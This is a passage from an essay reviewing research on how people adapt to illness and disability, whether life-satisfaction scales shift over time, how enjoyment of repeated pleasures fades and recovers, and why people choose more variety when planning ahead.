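Patients whose mood has recovered may still badly want to be well. Loewenstein and Ubel studied people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. They asked these patients to imagine having ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The patients' moods were similar to other people's, yet their median answer was 18 months. In earlier research, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

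Former patients can compare life with and without a colostomy from experience. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as people who had never had one.

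Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients did not remember what living with a colostomy was like and relied instead on a theory of how it must have affected them. Scale shift is a poor explanation, because the question asked for an amount of lifetime, and a month is the same length for everyone. But people's standards could have changed. Current patients may have built their days around what they could do, and former patients may have gone back to judging by what they can do now. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since someone who expects a reversal has less reason to get used to life with a bag. The study can't show which group is right, but it does show that having had an experience doesn't guarantee that a person will judge it reliably years later.

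Nor do people want to be healthy only because they fail to foresee adaptation. In another experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, thinking about how their feelings about past good and bad events had changed led people to expect a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a later study, the exercise made no significant difference to how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. They apparently cared about something besides how they would feel, such as what they would be able to do.

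Outsiders do not always exaggerate how bad a condition is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in chronic pain put a lower value on life with pain than people without it did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign. Someone who sees a wheelchair may imagine the worst, but may not notice that a person has back pain.

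*The Role of Disability Self-Concept in Adaptation to Congenital or Acquired Disability* (Bogart, 2014) offers evidence about standards. In this online survey of 226 people, those born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than those who acquired one later. Identifying as a disabled person and being confident in managing the disability partly accounted for the difference. Self-esteem did not, although people with higher self-esteem were generally more satisfied, so the people born disabled were probably not just more positive about everything.

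This fits Schimmack's explanation that their idea of a good life never assumed an able body. If so, "adaptation" is misleading, because they had no higher expectations to lower. But Bogart surveyed everyone only once, so the survey could not rule out that satisfaction also strengthens a person's identity and confidence. Nor could it rule out that the two groups used the scale differently.

Housing, as in the German panel, is still the clearest example of something people stop thinking about. Asking about each part of life separately reveals such lasting improvements, but doesn't determine how much each part should count.

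### Does a 7 keep its meaning?

The largest claims about scale shift concern whole countries. In many of them, average life satisfaction has stayed flat for decades while incomes rose, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. The treadmill explanation is that people's aspirations rose as fast as their incomes, so they became no more satisfied. Prati and Senik explore the alternative that people did become more satisfied but also rated their lives by a stricter standard.

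Surveys asked Americans where they stood on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and where they had stood five years earlier. The average answer was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but in 1964 people placed their lives of 1959 at only 5.92. They felt they had risen by almost a full step, while the average answer had risen by less than a quarter of a step.

If people remember their old satisfaction correctly and place it on today's scale, the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 measures how far the scale has moved. Prati and Senik chain such gaps together and estimate that Americans' satisfaction at least doubled between 1959 and 2008. In Ukraine, average scores were the same in 2018 and in 2023, during the Russian invasion. But Ukrainians in 2023 remembered their lives five years before as much better, so a similar correction implies a fall of almost two steps.

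This all depends on memory, though. Prati and Senik subtract 0.12 points from the gap because they found that people underrate their satisfaction of even two weeks earlier by that small amount. That correction would not remove the effect of a belief that life generally gets better. Fabian describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross in which students took a study-skills course that did not improve their skills. They rated themselves at 6 out of 10 before and after the course, but afterwards remembered having started at 4. Americans who believed in progress could likewise have remembered 1959 as worse than it was.

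The treadmill theory can also explain these memories. Easterlin argued that people asked about their past satisfaction judge their old circumstances by their present aspirations. A family that now has two cars then rates its one-car years low, even if it was as satisfied then as it is now. Prati and Senik accept that no study has definitively separated this explanation from scale shift. Scale shift is easier to believe in Ukraine, since the alternative is that people at war were as satisfied as before the invasion.

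Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tests for a change in the scale without relying on people's memories. If each step of the scale has become longer, the same event should change people's answers by fewer steps. Using about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022, Harrison found that the average effect of five events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, had shrunk by about 35%. But the events may also have become easier to bear, for example if being single or out of work now carries less stigma. Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each event was, which only partly addresses this problem.

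Harrison's other test gave a different answer. If people now rate the same level of satisfaction more strictly, we might expect their scores to be worse at predicting whether they leave a job or a partner. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* found that this link had not weakened. Harrison considers this weak evidence against the whole scale shifting up, but not against it stretching.

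The shifts seem smaller for individual events, but they matter for the recoveries that panel studies record. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found in British panel data that whatever lowers people's satisfaction usually also makes them grade more generously, and that this is especially true of unemployment and widowhood. Both may therefore do more harm than the raw scores suggest, and some of the recovery of widowed people may be a change in how they answer. Fabian cites a review of 19 studies of patients that found such shifts common but generally small.

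Fabian also asked 1,328 people to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, to rate their lives now, and to give the rating they would have given ten years earlier. For 13.6%, the line and the ratings disagreed in ways that scale shift could explain. For more than half of that group, the ratings moved in the opposite direction to the line, and some people may just have been careless. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) have since found, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, that the steps of such scales are close to evenly spaced. That supports comparing scores from a single survey, but it doesn't show that a 7 means the same after twenty years.

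### Contentment with too little

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would leave a problem that philosophers have argued about since the 1980s. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He does not suffer from having no grapes, but that hardly justifies keeping them out of his reach.

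The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. He argued that people with no hope of improvement learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, because constant grief would make their lives unbearable. He cited a 1944 survey in Bengal, the year after a famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows complained about their health, although widows were among the most deprived people there.

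The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had never known other conditions, so they did not think theirs were unhealthy. After a government programme taught them what they could ask for, they became angry and demanded water and electricity. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that governments should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, as well as how content they are.

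The argument is that contentment doesn't show that deprivation is harmless, since a person can be content and still die early of a disease that clean water would have prevented. It applies even if deprived people really are content.

Disability scholars object when others apply this reasoning to disabled people. Outsiders consistently overestimate how unhappy disabled people are, which researchers call the disability paradox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that dismissing disabled people's reports of good lives as mere adaptation assumes what it should prove, because nobody would call their contentment "adaptive" without having already decided that disability is bad. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man's satisfaction with being gay in a country that punishes him for it. He has good reason to want different laws, but that doesn't necessarily give him reason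 to want a different sexuality.

Defenders of subjective measures can add that people's answers often reflect hardship, as they did with unemployment and the TECHO families' shacks, so adaptation hides some deprivation but far from all of it.

The objection is strongest where people know the alternatives and could take them. We learn more from a deaf man who declines an available implant than from Nussbaum's villagers before they had ever seen a tap. But many of the colostomy patients were content and would still have given up a year or more of life to be rid of the bag. Their answers are good evidence both that life with a colostomy can go well and that a colostomy is worth preventing.

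### Maximizing satisfaction, or overruling it

An optimizer that aims at reported satisfaction can succeed by improving people's lives or by lowering their expectations. In Prati and Senik's formula, reducing *k* by one raises every score by a point without making anyone more satisfied, and a government could try to do this by hiding how well people live elsewhere. Even an agency that meant no harm might well have cancelled the programme that taught Nussbaum's villagers to want clean water, if it judged its programmes by satisfaction surveys.

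Smaller distortions can affect ordinary comparisons, such as those between charities. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* criticises the Happier Lives Institute for basing its estimates on life satisfaction without correcting for scale shift. If the shift reduced every programme's measured effect by the same proportion, the ranking of charities would not change. But if money raised people's idea of the best possible life and therapy did not, the ranking would underrate cash transfers.

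Ignoring what people report has its own dangers. A health service that relied on the public's view of colostomies would place a low value on each year lived with one. It would then have more reason to prevent colostomies, which patients might welcome, but less reason to pay for treatment that keeps people with colostomies alive. Overruling what people report can also do harm in everyday care. Bogart advises health professionals to help patients build a positive identity as disabled people instead of trying to make them "normal", which may leave them always comparing themselves with a body they do not have.

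Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither happiness nor choice is enough on its own to judge welfare, and that policy has to combine them in a way that depends on the case. This makes the optimizer's task harder, because it no longer has a single number to maximize. For the cellist, it would need information on how her days feel, what she thinks of her life without music, and whether she would risk an operation to hear again.

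## How does the enjoyment of a repeated pleasure fade and recover?

Satiation is easier to study than hedonic adaptation because researchers can play someone the same song repeatedly and ask how much they enjoyed it each time. They cannot make people go deaf or fall in love to study how they adapt.

In a typical experiment, participants repeatedly consume something they like and rate their enjoyment after each repetition. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) describes one in which people heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. They enjoyed it at first, but much less after the sixth play.

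Food researchers often use a different design, in which participants taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they want no more, and then rate them all again. Redden reports that liking drops much more for the food they have just eaten than for the others, except those that share its flavour, texture, shape or smell. Fullness alone would not explain this difference, because it should make people like all the foods less. The difference is greatest a couple of minutes after eating and hardly shrinks over the next hour.

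These experiments may exaggerate how fast people tire of things in ordinary life. Redden and a colleague found that people who counted their swallows while eating lost enjoyment faster than people who did not. Rating a song after every play could likewise make people notice how often they have heard it.

### When liking rises first

Repetition can also make people like something more. In an experiment that Redden cites, people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week and came to like it more, though they had expected to like it less. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, because repeated exposure alone is enough to produce it.

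The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained how liking changes with repetition as the sum of two processes: people like a thing more as it becomes familiar, but they also tire of it. If familiarity has the stronger effect at first, liking rises to a peak and then falls. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, summarise two reviews that broadly support this. One fitted 268 curves from 81 articles and found a rise followed by a fall overall, but the opposite for sounds. The other found that 50 of 57 studies of musical taste were compatible with the theory, but the test was lenient because a study could pass by finding only the rise or only the fall.

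Sguerra and colleagues, who work for the streaming service Deezer, looked for the same pattern in its records. They studied seven newly released albums and 125,000 listeners who had come across at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. They counted letting a song play for at least 30 seconds as a sign of interest. Interest rose over the first plays, peaked at about the twelfth and then declined, but the changes were small. By their fitted equation, the chance of listening was about 79% at the start, just under 80% at the peak and 75% by the fortieth time. For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, interest only fell.

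In *Ex2Vec* (2023), Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin grouped listeners' histories with new songs by how many times in total the person encountered the song. Interest started at about the same level in every group. It fell from the beginning among people who encountered a song no more than 16 times. In the other groups it rose first, and it rose highest in the group with the most encounters. People who like a song will choose to play it more, so this doesn't prove that repetition made them like it. A person can also leave a song running without enjoying it. Still, together with the yogurt experiment, the data suggest that a planner who discards everything that gets a lukewarm first reaction will lose some things that people would have come to like.

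### Why enjoyment fades

Redden divides the causes of satiation into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and reflection on how much one has already had.

Bodily feedback, which is what most people mean by feeling full, explains only part of why enjoyment fades, even for food. It does explain why a thirsty person enjoys the first sip of lemonade more than the last, since drinking quenches her thirst. But liking for a food can fall within two minutes, long before anyone has digested it, and the fall does not depend closely on how many calories the food contains. In SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series from a society for researchers on eating, one scientist recalls serving people food that differed by up to 450 calories before letting them eat freely. He expected large differences in their hunger and in how much they ate later, but found none.

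The body's response to food may matter more when people eat the same meal on different days. In one study, people's liking for spaghetti bolognese fell more over five occasions if they ate a low-calorie version instead of the regular one. They may have learned that the low-calorie dish did not satisfy them, though Redden does not offer this explanation.

Perception changes faster. The drinker's sense of taste adjusts, so the lemonade seems less sweet, and her attention drifts to the people in the room. People apparently have to notice a thing to get used to it. Participants who were repeatedly presented with pizza salivated less and less, but the decline was smaller if they were distracted by a hard visual memory task than if they were doing an easy one.

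The evidence for reflection comes from experiments that hold the amount constant and change only how large it seems. *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline* (Kim, 2023) describes an experiment in which everyone looked at a pleasant photograph 20 times. The researchers led some participants to think that 20 was a lot and others to think it was few. Those who thought it was a lot enjoyed the photograph less, although both groups' bodies and eyes had received the same input.

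Kim's own experiments varied how the items were grouped. Someone might see six photographs in groups of three, two and then one, or the same six in the same order in groups of one, two and then three. People tired of the items more slowly when the groups shrank. Kim's explanation is that people compare each group with the one before, so shrinking groups make the total seem smaller.

Just imagining eating a food repeatedly can make people tire of it. People who imagined eating a cube of cheese 30 times were more tired of cheese afterwards than people who imagined moving one. This effect may be less general than it first appeared, because *Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake* found that imagined eating reduced real eating only when people's self-control wasn't already depleted.

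### What counts as the same thing

Labels can affect how quickly people tire of a repeated pleasure. In *Reducing Satiation*, Redden (2008) had participants eat jelly beans one at a time while a screen showed either each bean's flavour, such as "cherry" or "orange", or just the word "jellybean". Everyone ate the same assortment, but enjoyment fell more slowly among those who saw the flavours. Redden attributes this to the specific names drawing people's attention to the differences between the beans, which made eating them feel less repetitive.

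The effect may not be much use outside the laboratory. Embling, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Food-variety-focused labelling does not increase ideal portion size*, point out that Redden's participants could not see the whole assortment or decide how much to eat. They tested the idea on ordinary foods, describing a bag of crisps, for example, either as a "snack mix" or as wheels, sticks, curls and ridged crisps. The detailed labels did not change the portions that 294 people chose from photographs, or how full they expected to feel. In a second study, the labels did not affect how much of a snack 99 people ate when they could have as much as they liked. Embling and colleagues did not track enjoyment from bite to bite, so the jelly bean result could still be correct, but a planner could not rely on new names to keep someone interested in the same dinner.

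How much a pleasure must vary to stay enjoyable may also depend on the time between repetitions. Within one sitting, people tire more of the colour of M&M's they have been eating than of the other colours, although all the colours taste alike. Over several days, small differences seem to matter less. In *Food characteristics, long-term habituation and energy intake. Laboratory and field studies*, Epstein, Fletcher and colleagues served people dinner on five days. People ate less and less macaroni cheese even when they got a slightly different kind each time, but they did not eat less when the dinners were very different. This may be because by the next day people remember only that they had macaroni cheese, and not which kind.

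Consuming something in a new way can briefly make it more enjoyable. *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their hands, but only in the first round, while chopsticks were still new.

The enjoyment of a repeated act may fade more slowly when the act benefits someone else. O'Brien and a colleague gave participants $5 a day for five days. Some bought themselves the same treat each day, such as a coffee, while others spent the money on someone else in the same way each day, such as by putting it in a café's tip jar. Happiness declined more slowly among the givers. The researchers found a similar difference when everyone played the same game and the winnings went either to the player or to a charity. The slower decline therefore doesn't seem to depend on a different person benefiting each time, as may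 happen with a tip jar.

### How long recovery takes

Some pleasures need more than a day to recover but do so within a week. Live Science's *Want to Lose Weight?* describes a study in which 32 women came to a laboratory five times and earned servings of macaroni cheese by doing a computer task. Half came on five consecutive days, and they ate less as the days passed. The other half came once a week for five weeks, and by the end they were eating about 30 calories more than at the start.

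Enjoyment of a song can take much longer to recover. *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009) reports experiments in which people consumed something until they no longer enjoyed it. In one, participants heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, and three weeks later their enjoyment had apparently hardly recovered.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is how many repetitions people had before a break. The women who came weekly never ate the dish several days running, while the listeners heard all 20 choruses before they got a rest. It may be easier to prevent satiation with short breaks than to undo it with a long one. When Galak and colleagues played people their favourite song nine times, enjoyment fell substantially if the plays were back to back, but not significantly if there was a minute between them. The groups were small (only 20 people heard their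 song back to back), so a modest decline in the group that had breaks could have gone unnoticed.

Hunger returns every day and makes food attractive again, but people have no comparable need to hear a particular chorus. Also, the song study measured enjoyment, while the macaroni study measured how hard the women worked for food and how much they ate. Someone who finds a dish a little dull may still finish it when she is hungry.

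Memory probably matters too. Before hearing the song again, some listeners had to recall other musicians they had heard during the three weeks, and they enjoyed the song as much as ever. The others had presumably heard plenty of other music too, but it did not come to mind, which Galak, Redden and Kruger call "variety amnesia". If a brief reminder can restore the pleasure, the song had not worn out. But the reminder may have changed how people rated the song more than how it sounded to them, a problem that also arises with ratings of life satisfaction.

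### How much people differ

In *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022), Galak, Kim and Redden found that enjoyment of a repeated pleasure typically stays flat, declines steadily or drops almost at once, depending on the person. Each person's pattern is fairly stable, so their response to one thing helps predict their response to another, or to the same thing later. The pattern also helps predict whether and when they will choose to have the thing again. A taste for effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, explains part of the difference between people.

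Average curves are misleading when people tire of a pleasure at different rates. Suppose ten people rate a song 8 on first hearing. After six plays, five of them still rate it 8 and the other five rate it 2. The average has fallen to 5, which looks like moderate boredom, but nobody in the group is moderately bored. A planner who gave everyone a rest after the sixth play would interrupt the five who still enjoy the song, and the rest would come too late for the five who had tired of it.

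Satiation also varies with age and weight. On Deezer, listeners aged 21 or under started with less interest in new songs than older listeners, but their interest rose more and then fell faster. Among children aged 8 to 12, *Sensitization and habituation of motivated behavior in overweight and non-overweight children* (2008) found that overweight children worked for macaroni cheese and pizza longer than non-overweight children before their efforts declined. Both groups started working again when the researchers offered chocolate. These group averages don't reliably predict how any one child will respond.

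### Expecting repeats to be dull

People are not good at predicting their own satiation. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first, researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum. Some visitors predicted how much they would enjoy going through it again immediately, and others went through it again. Those making predictions expected the second visit to be duller than the first, but those who went again enjoyed both visits equally, according to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*.

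O'Brien found the same error with a film and a video game. Even when enjoyment fell, it fell less than people had predicted. He argues that people imagining a repeat can replay only what they noticed the first time, while people who actually repeat the experience also notice things they missed. The error was larger for more complex things, and new discoveries statistically accounted for part of it. This suggests that a museum or a film may stay enjoyable through repetition better than a jelly bean, which leaves less to discover.

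O'Brien found that people paid to avoid repeats they would have enjoyed at least as much as the new option. After watching a virtual walking tour of a city, 92% of participants in one study chose a tour of a new city over seeing the first again. Most were willing to give up part of their payment to avoid the repeat, about 12% on average.

People make a similar mistake about conversation. *Keep Talking* found that people expected to run out of things to say and to enjoy a conversation less as it went on, but their enjoyment held steady or increased. In one of its studies, people chose to spend less time talking and more time alone than would have been best for their enjoyment.

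People can also expect too little satiation. According to Redden, they underestimate how quickly they will tire of a product once they own it. They also fail to see that breaks would help. In one experiment, people enjoyed a massage for longer when it was interrupted, although beforehand they would have chosen no interruptions.

People also do not reliably return to a pleasure once their enjoyment of it has recovered. In five experiments, Hagen and O'Brien (2025), *Lost time undermines return behavior*, found that a long gap makes people less willing to return to something they love, although one might expect it to make them keener. If the brother has not asked for lasagne in a year, his sister should not assume that he is still tired of it.

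### What a planner would have to measure

To decide how often to serve lasagne, the sister would need to know how quickly her brother tires of it and how quickly his liking returns. She could measure the decline by serving it every day for a week, but to measure the recovery she would have to try different gaps between servings. She would get a range, as with the macaroni, where recovery took somewhere between a day and a week. She would also have to find out whether cannelloni counts as a change or as more lasagne, and the answer might be different for a single dinner than over a month.

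Published averages could give her a starting point, but she would still need to learn whether he tires of things at once or hardly at all. She couldn't rely on his own predictions, since he might well dismiss dishes he would enjoy again. Asking him to rate every meal might make him tire of them sooner. She could watch how much he leaves on his plate, although that also depends on how hungry he is. If his pattern is as stable as Galak, Kim and Redden's results suggest, what she learns from the lasagne should give her a reasonable first guess about the detective series.

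## Do people choose the amount of variety they enjoy most?

The sister could avoid most of this measuring by letting her brother choose his own dinners, but his choices would depend on when she asked. People who pick several items ahead of time usually choose more variety than people who pick each one just before they have it. Psychologists call this diversification bias, although not everyone agrees that it is a bias.

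### Reasons for switching

Satiation is the most obvious reason to seek variety. In 1982 the marketing researcher Leigh McAlister proposed that people tire of a product's attributes, such as sweetness, and not just of the product itself. On this theory, drinking cola also makes lemonade less appealing, but has little effect on the appeal of salted peanuts. Since satiation wears off, someone might alternate between two drinks for years without changing her mind about which is better.

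People also switch between options when they are not tired of any of them. Read and Loewenstein (1995) discuss two reasons for this in *Diversification Bias*. Someone who is unsure which snacks he likes may choose three different ones to avoid the risk of three bad ones, though he also gives up the chance of three excellent ones. He may also choose different snacks to find out which he likes best.

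Being in a group also affects how much variety people choose. In *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings*, Ariely tracked what groups ordered to eat and drink. People at the same table ordered a wider range of dishes than chance would produce. With beer, the extra variety disappeared when people had to choose individually. A study of wine suggested that people in a group use their orders to gather information and appear unique, but enjoy what they order less.

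Some of the variety people choose comes from how the choice is set up. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* gives the example of a bouquet of four flowers, each a rose or a tulip. If a customer adds one flower at a time, there are 16 possible sequences, and 14 of them produce a mixed bouquet, so picking at random would give a mixed bouquet 88% of the time. If the florist instead sells every combination ready-made, there are five bouquets and three are mixed, so the figure falls to 60%. Real customers don't pick at random, but the setup still affects them, most of all when they like the flowers about equally. An optimizer trained on sales would therefore be wrong if it treated everyone who bought a mixed bouquet as wanting variety.

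### The snack experiments

In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson had people choose a snack for each of three days. Of those who chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day. Simonson and a colleague later found a similar pattern in families' yogurt purchases. The more yogurt a family bought at once, the more flavours it chose, and large purchases often included unusual flavours that the family never bought separately.

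Read and Loewenstein repeated the snack experiment with 378 students in classes that met once a week. The students chose from six snacks, including chocolate bars, tortilla chips and peanuts. Among students who chose in advance, 45% picked three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who chose week by week.

The researchers also tested several explanations that would make the difference reasonable. If students who chose in advance were unsure of their tastes or wanted to try things out, tasting every snack beforehand should have reduced the variety they chose. It did not, and 46% still picked three different snacks. Forgetting what they had eaten before also does not seem to explain why students who chose week by week picked less variety. They chose hardly any more when the researchers told them that they would be choosing three times and showed them their earlier choices.

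In the second and third weeks, the researchers asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack, though they could not exchange it. Of the 84 students who answered these questions in full, more than half were content with their plans. Of the 37 who wanted at least one change, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes of mind would more often have added variety, because there were six snacks to choose from.

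### Why plans contain so much variety

Read and Loewenstein's main explanation is that people imagine the time between occasions as shorter than it is, which they call time contraction. They describe satiation with a standard economic formula. In a simplified version, a set of snacks has this value:

value = a₁ × q₁^r + a₂ × q₂^r

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are how much the person likes one serving of their favourite snack and one of their second favourite, and *q₁* and *q₂* are how many servings of each the set contains. The number *r* is between 0 and 1. It is lower when repeats lose their appeal faster, and it approaches 1 as the time between snacks grows.

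Suppose the favourite is worth 10 and the other snack is worth 8. If someone eats two snacks together and *r* is 0.5, two favourites are worth 14.1 and one of each is worth 18, so variety is better. If she eats them a week apart and *r* is 1, two favourites are worth 20 and one of each is still worth 18. Time contraction means that she works out *r* as if the gap were only a fraction of its real length. In the extreme case, she would plan the next two Tuesdays as if they were one sitting, and choose one of each, worth 18, over two favourites, worth 20.

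The order in which students scheduled their snacks supports this explanation. A student who expected to be tired of her favourite after a week but ready for it again after two would put the other snack in the middle. Among students who chose two of one snack and one of another, 65% of those who chose in advance put the single snack in the middle, compared with 28% of those who chose week by week, which is close to the one in three expected by chance.

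People also plan less variety when something draws their attention to the length of the gap between servings. Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Of the students asked about weeks first, 43% wanted three different snacks for the three weeks, compared with only 26% of those asked about days first. In a smaller experiment with real snacks, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

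Time contraction can affect much longer plans. People imagined making two weekend visits six months apart, one to friends and one to an aunt they disliked. Among those who considered only the six-month gap, 75% wanted to see the aunt first, apparently to get the visit over with, as they would if the weekends were close together. Among those who had first considered the same visits a week apart, 39% wanted to see the aunt first when the gap was six months.

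Read and Loewenstein's other explanation, choice bracketing, is that people who choose for several occasions at once treat them as one, so they look for a good mixture instead of the best item for each occasion. Read and Loewenstein tested this on Halloween in 1993 with children who called at two neighbouring houses. At one house, 13 children could take any two chocolate bars from two kinds, and all of them took one of each. Another 25 children took one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, and only 12 ended up with two different bars. All the bars went into the children's bags to eat later, so the difference is unlikely to come from how far apart the children imagined eating them.

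But 12 out of 25 is also about what we would expect if the children had picked at random. The two kinds of bar were very similar, so many children may not have cared which they got. If so, taking one of each made them no worse off, and the experiment shows that people mix sets by habit but not that the habit harms them.

### Is it a mistake?

Most shoppers buy several yogurts and later eat whichever one they feel like. In the snack experiments, students who chose in advance did not have this freedom, because they had to assign a snack to each date and then accept it.

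Suppose a woman buys two yogurts, one for each of the next two days. Strawberry is always worth 10 to her. Vanilla is worth 12 on some days and 6 on others, equally often, and she finds out which only on the day. Two strawberry yogurts are worth 20. One of each, eaten in an order fixed in advance, is worth 10 + 9 = 19 on average. But if she can choose each day, she eats the vanilla on the first day if it is worth 12 then, for a total of 22. Otherwise she saves it for the second day, for an expected total of 19. The average is 20.5, so she does best to buy one of each, even though she never tires of strawberry.

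In *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, Fox and Semple (2024) develop a general model of this kind, in which shoppers consider what each choice will leave in the fridge. They conclude from choice experiments and household purchases that people act as the model predicts and that diversification bias does not explain their behaviour. The model predicts that households that eat yogurt slowly will buy more variety than households that eat it quickly, and purchase records show this pattern. If satiation explained the difference, the households that eat yogurt quickly would be expected to buy more variety, because they have less time to recover between pots.

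If Fox and Semple are right, the students may have applied a sensible shopping habit in a situation where it could not help them. That would still be a mistake, but a less serious one than misjudging their own tastes, and it would seldom do them much harm outside the laboratory. It could matter a great deal to someone whose meals another person schedules, since he would have to eat each item on its assigned day.

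### What later replications cover

Gilad Feldman's team at the University of Hong Kong has repeated many classic studies of choice using analysis plans registered in advance. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven studies with 896 Americans and found support for six. They left out Simonson's snack experiment and Read and Loewenstein's studies, which they classified as field experiments.

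Researchers repeated a study in which people imagined a week at a hotel that offered free bread pudding. In the original, people who ordered for the whole week at once wanted 2.3 puddings, while people who ordered separately for the weekdays and the weekend wanted 4. The new study found an effect in the same direction, but it was 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 1.21 in the original. This supports the idea that grouping choices together changes them, though people were choosing how many puddings to have, not how much variety.

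*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022), a thesis from the same university, reports a replication with 607 people of the related finding that people spread their choices across whatever categories they are given. In one task, participants divided a university's financial aid between families in different income brackets, so changing the brackets could change who got the money. Li found the effect again, though it was smaller than in the original studies where the two could be compared. People who said they liked diverse choices were no more prone to it, which suggests that participants were responding more to the categories than to any taste for variety.

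The original participants in that task were Duke University students, who were dividing Duke's money. A reviewer in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) objected that many people in an online sample might never have heard of Duke. Grouping may also have less effect on what people choose for themselves to eat or use. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (2018), Reichelson, Zax and colleagues ran three experiments based on another of the original studies and found that grouping the options did not reliably affect people's choices.

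These replications therefore provide little evidence for or against the snack result. That result still has reasonable support, because Read and Loewenstein reproduced it in a large sample and other researchers have found the same pattern with music.

### When variety is worth having

Whether people enjoy the extra variety seems to depend on how quickly one item follows another. In Galak and colleagues' experiment, some participants heard their favourite song nine times, with or without breaks, while others heard a random mixture of their three favourites. All 106 participants then rated the whole experience from 1 to 9.

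| | Favourite song only | Three favourite songs |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 4.65 | 7.44 |
| One minute between songs | 6.21 | 4.33 |

Without breaks between songs, people enjoyed the mixture much more than hearing the best song repeatedly. With a minute between songs, they preferred the repetition. Satiation explains only part of this reversal. As expected, breaks raised the rating of repetition, by about 1.6 points. But they also lowered the rating of the mixture by 3.1 points, and satiation doesn't explain why a short pause would make a varied playlist less enjoyable. The pauses may have irritated people, who spent them watching a loading bar or solving anagrams, but everyone in the spaced groups had the same pauses, so irritation alone doesn't explain why only the mixture's rating fell.

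In another experiment, 70 students made playlists of ten pieces from a library of nine. When there were two minutes between pieces, students who planned the whole list chose 7.3 different pieces on average, while those who chose one piece at a time chose 5.8. The planners also enjoyed the music less (0.06 versus 1.71 on a scale from −4 to 4). When the pieces played without breaks, the two groups chose similar amounts of variety and enjoyed the music about equally. Diversification bias therefore seems to arise when people overlook the gaps between pieces.

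Galak and colleagues found a similar result with photographs. They asked people to fill 16 places in a slideshow from 12 pictures of beaches. People who planned ahead chose between nine and ten different pictures, whether the gap between pictures was zero or 90 seconds. With 90-second gaps, people who chose as they went along used 8.4 different pictures, only about one fewer than the planners, but enjoyed the slideshow 2.4 points more on the same nine-point scale. One extra picture can hardly explain such a large difference in enjoyment. Choosing at the time also lets people pick what suits their mood, as in Fox and Semple's model, and gives them something to do while they wait.

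In *Which Is Better*, Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) tested more directly whether people like varied sets. Participants chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other, and liked the sets with little variety most. People who chose both tracks together were still more likely to choose a varied set. This is hard to reconcile with Galak and colleagues' finding that variety is better when there are no breaks, unless two tracks are too few for people to tire of them.

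In a second experiment, participants chose between gambles that differed in their average payout. People who made all their choices together took many more of the gambles with low average payouts than people who chose one at a time, and enjoyed them less. Variety clearly made people worse off here, because every switch away from the best gamble lowered their expected winnings.

Some pleasures need longer gaps than others to stay enjoyable. Galak and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch participants ate pasta with a curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and became considerably tired of it. A weekly gap was long enough to prevent this among the women who earned servings of macaroni cheese, but they ate it only five times. However, someone with a strong favourite or a settled habit, such as drinking coffee every morning, may not be inclined to plan too much variety.

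### Remembering variety more fondly

People sometimes choose too much variety even when they choose in the moment. In the experiments in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999), people switched to songs they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed replaying one they liked more. There was no evidence that switching made the favourite sound better afterwards by contrast, which might have made it worthwhile. Looking back, however, people rated varied sequences more highly than sequences of only their preferred songs, although they had enjoyed the varied ones less while listening.

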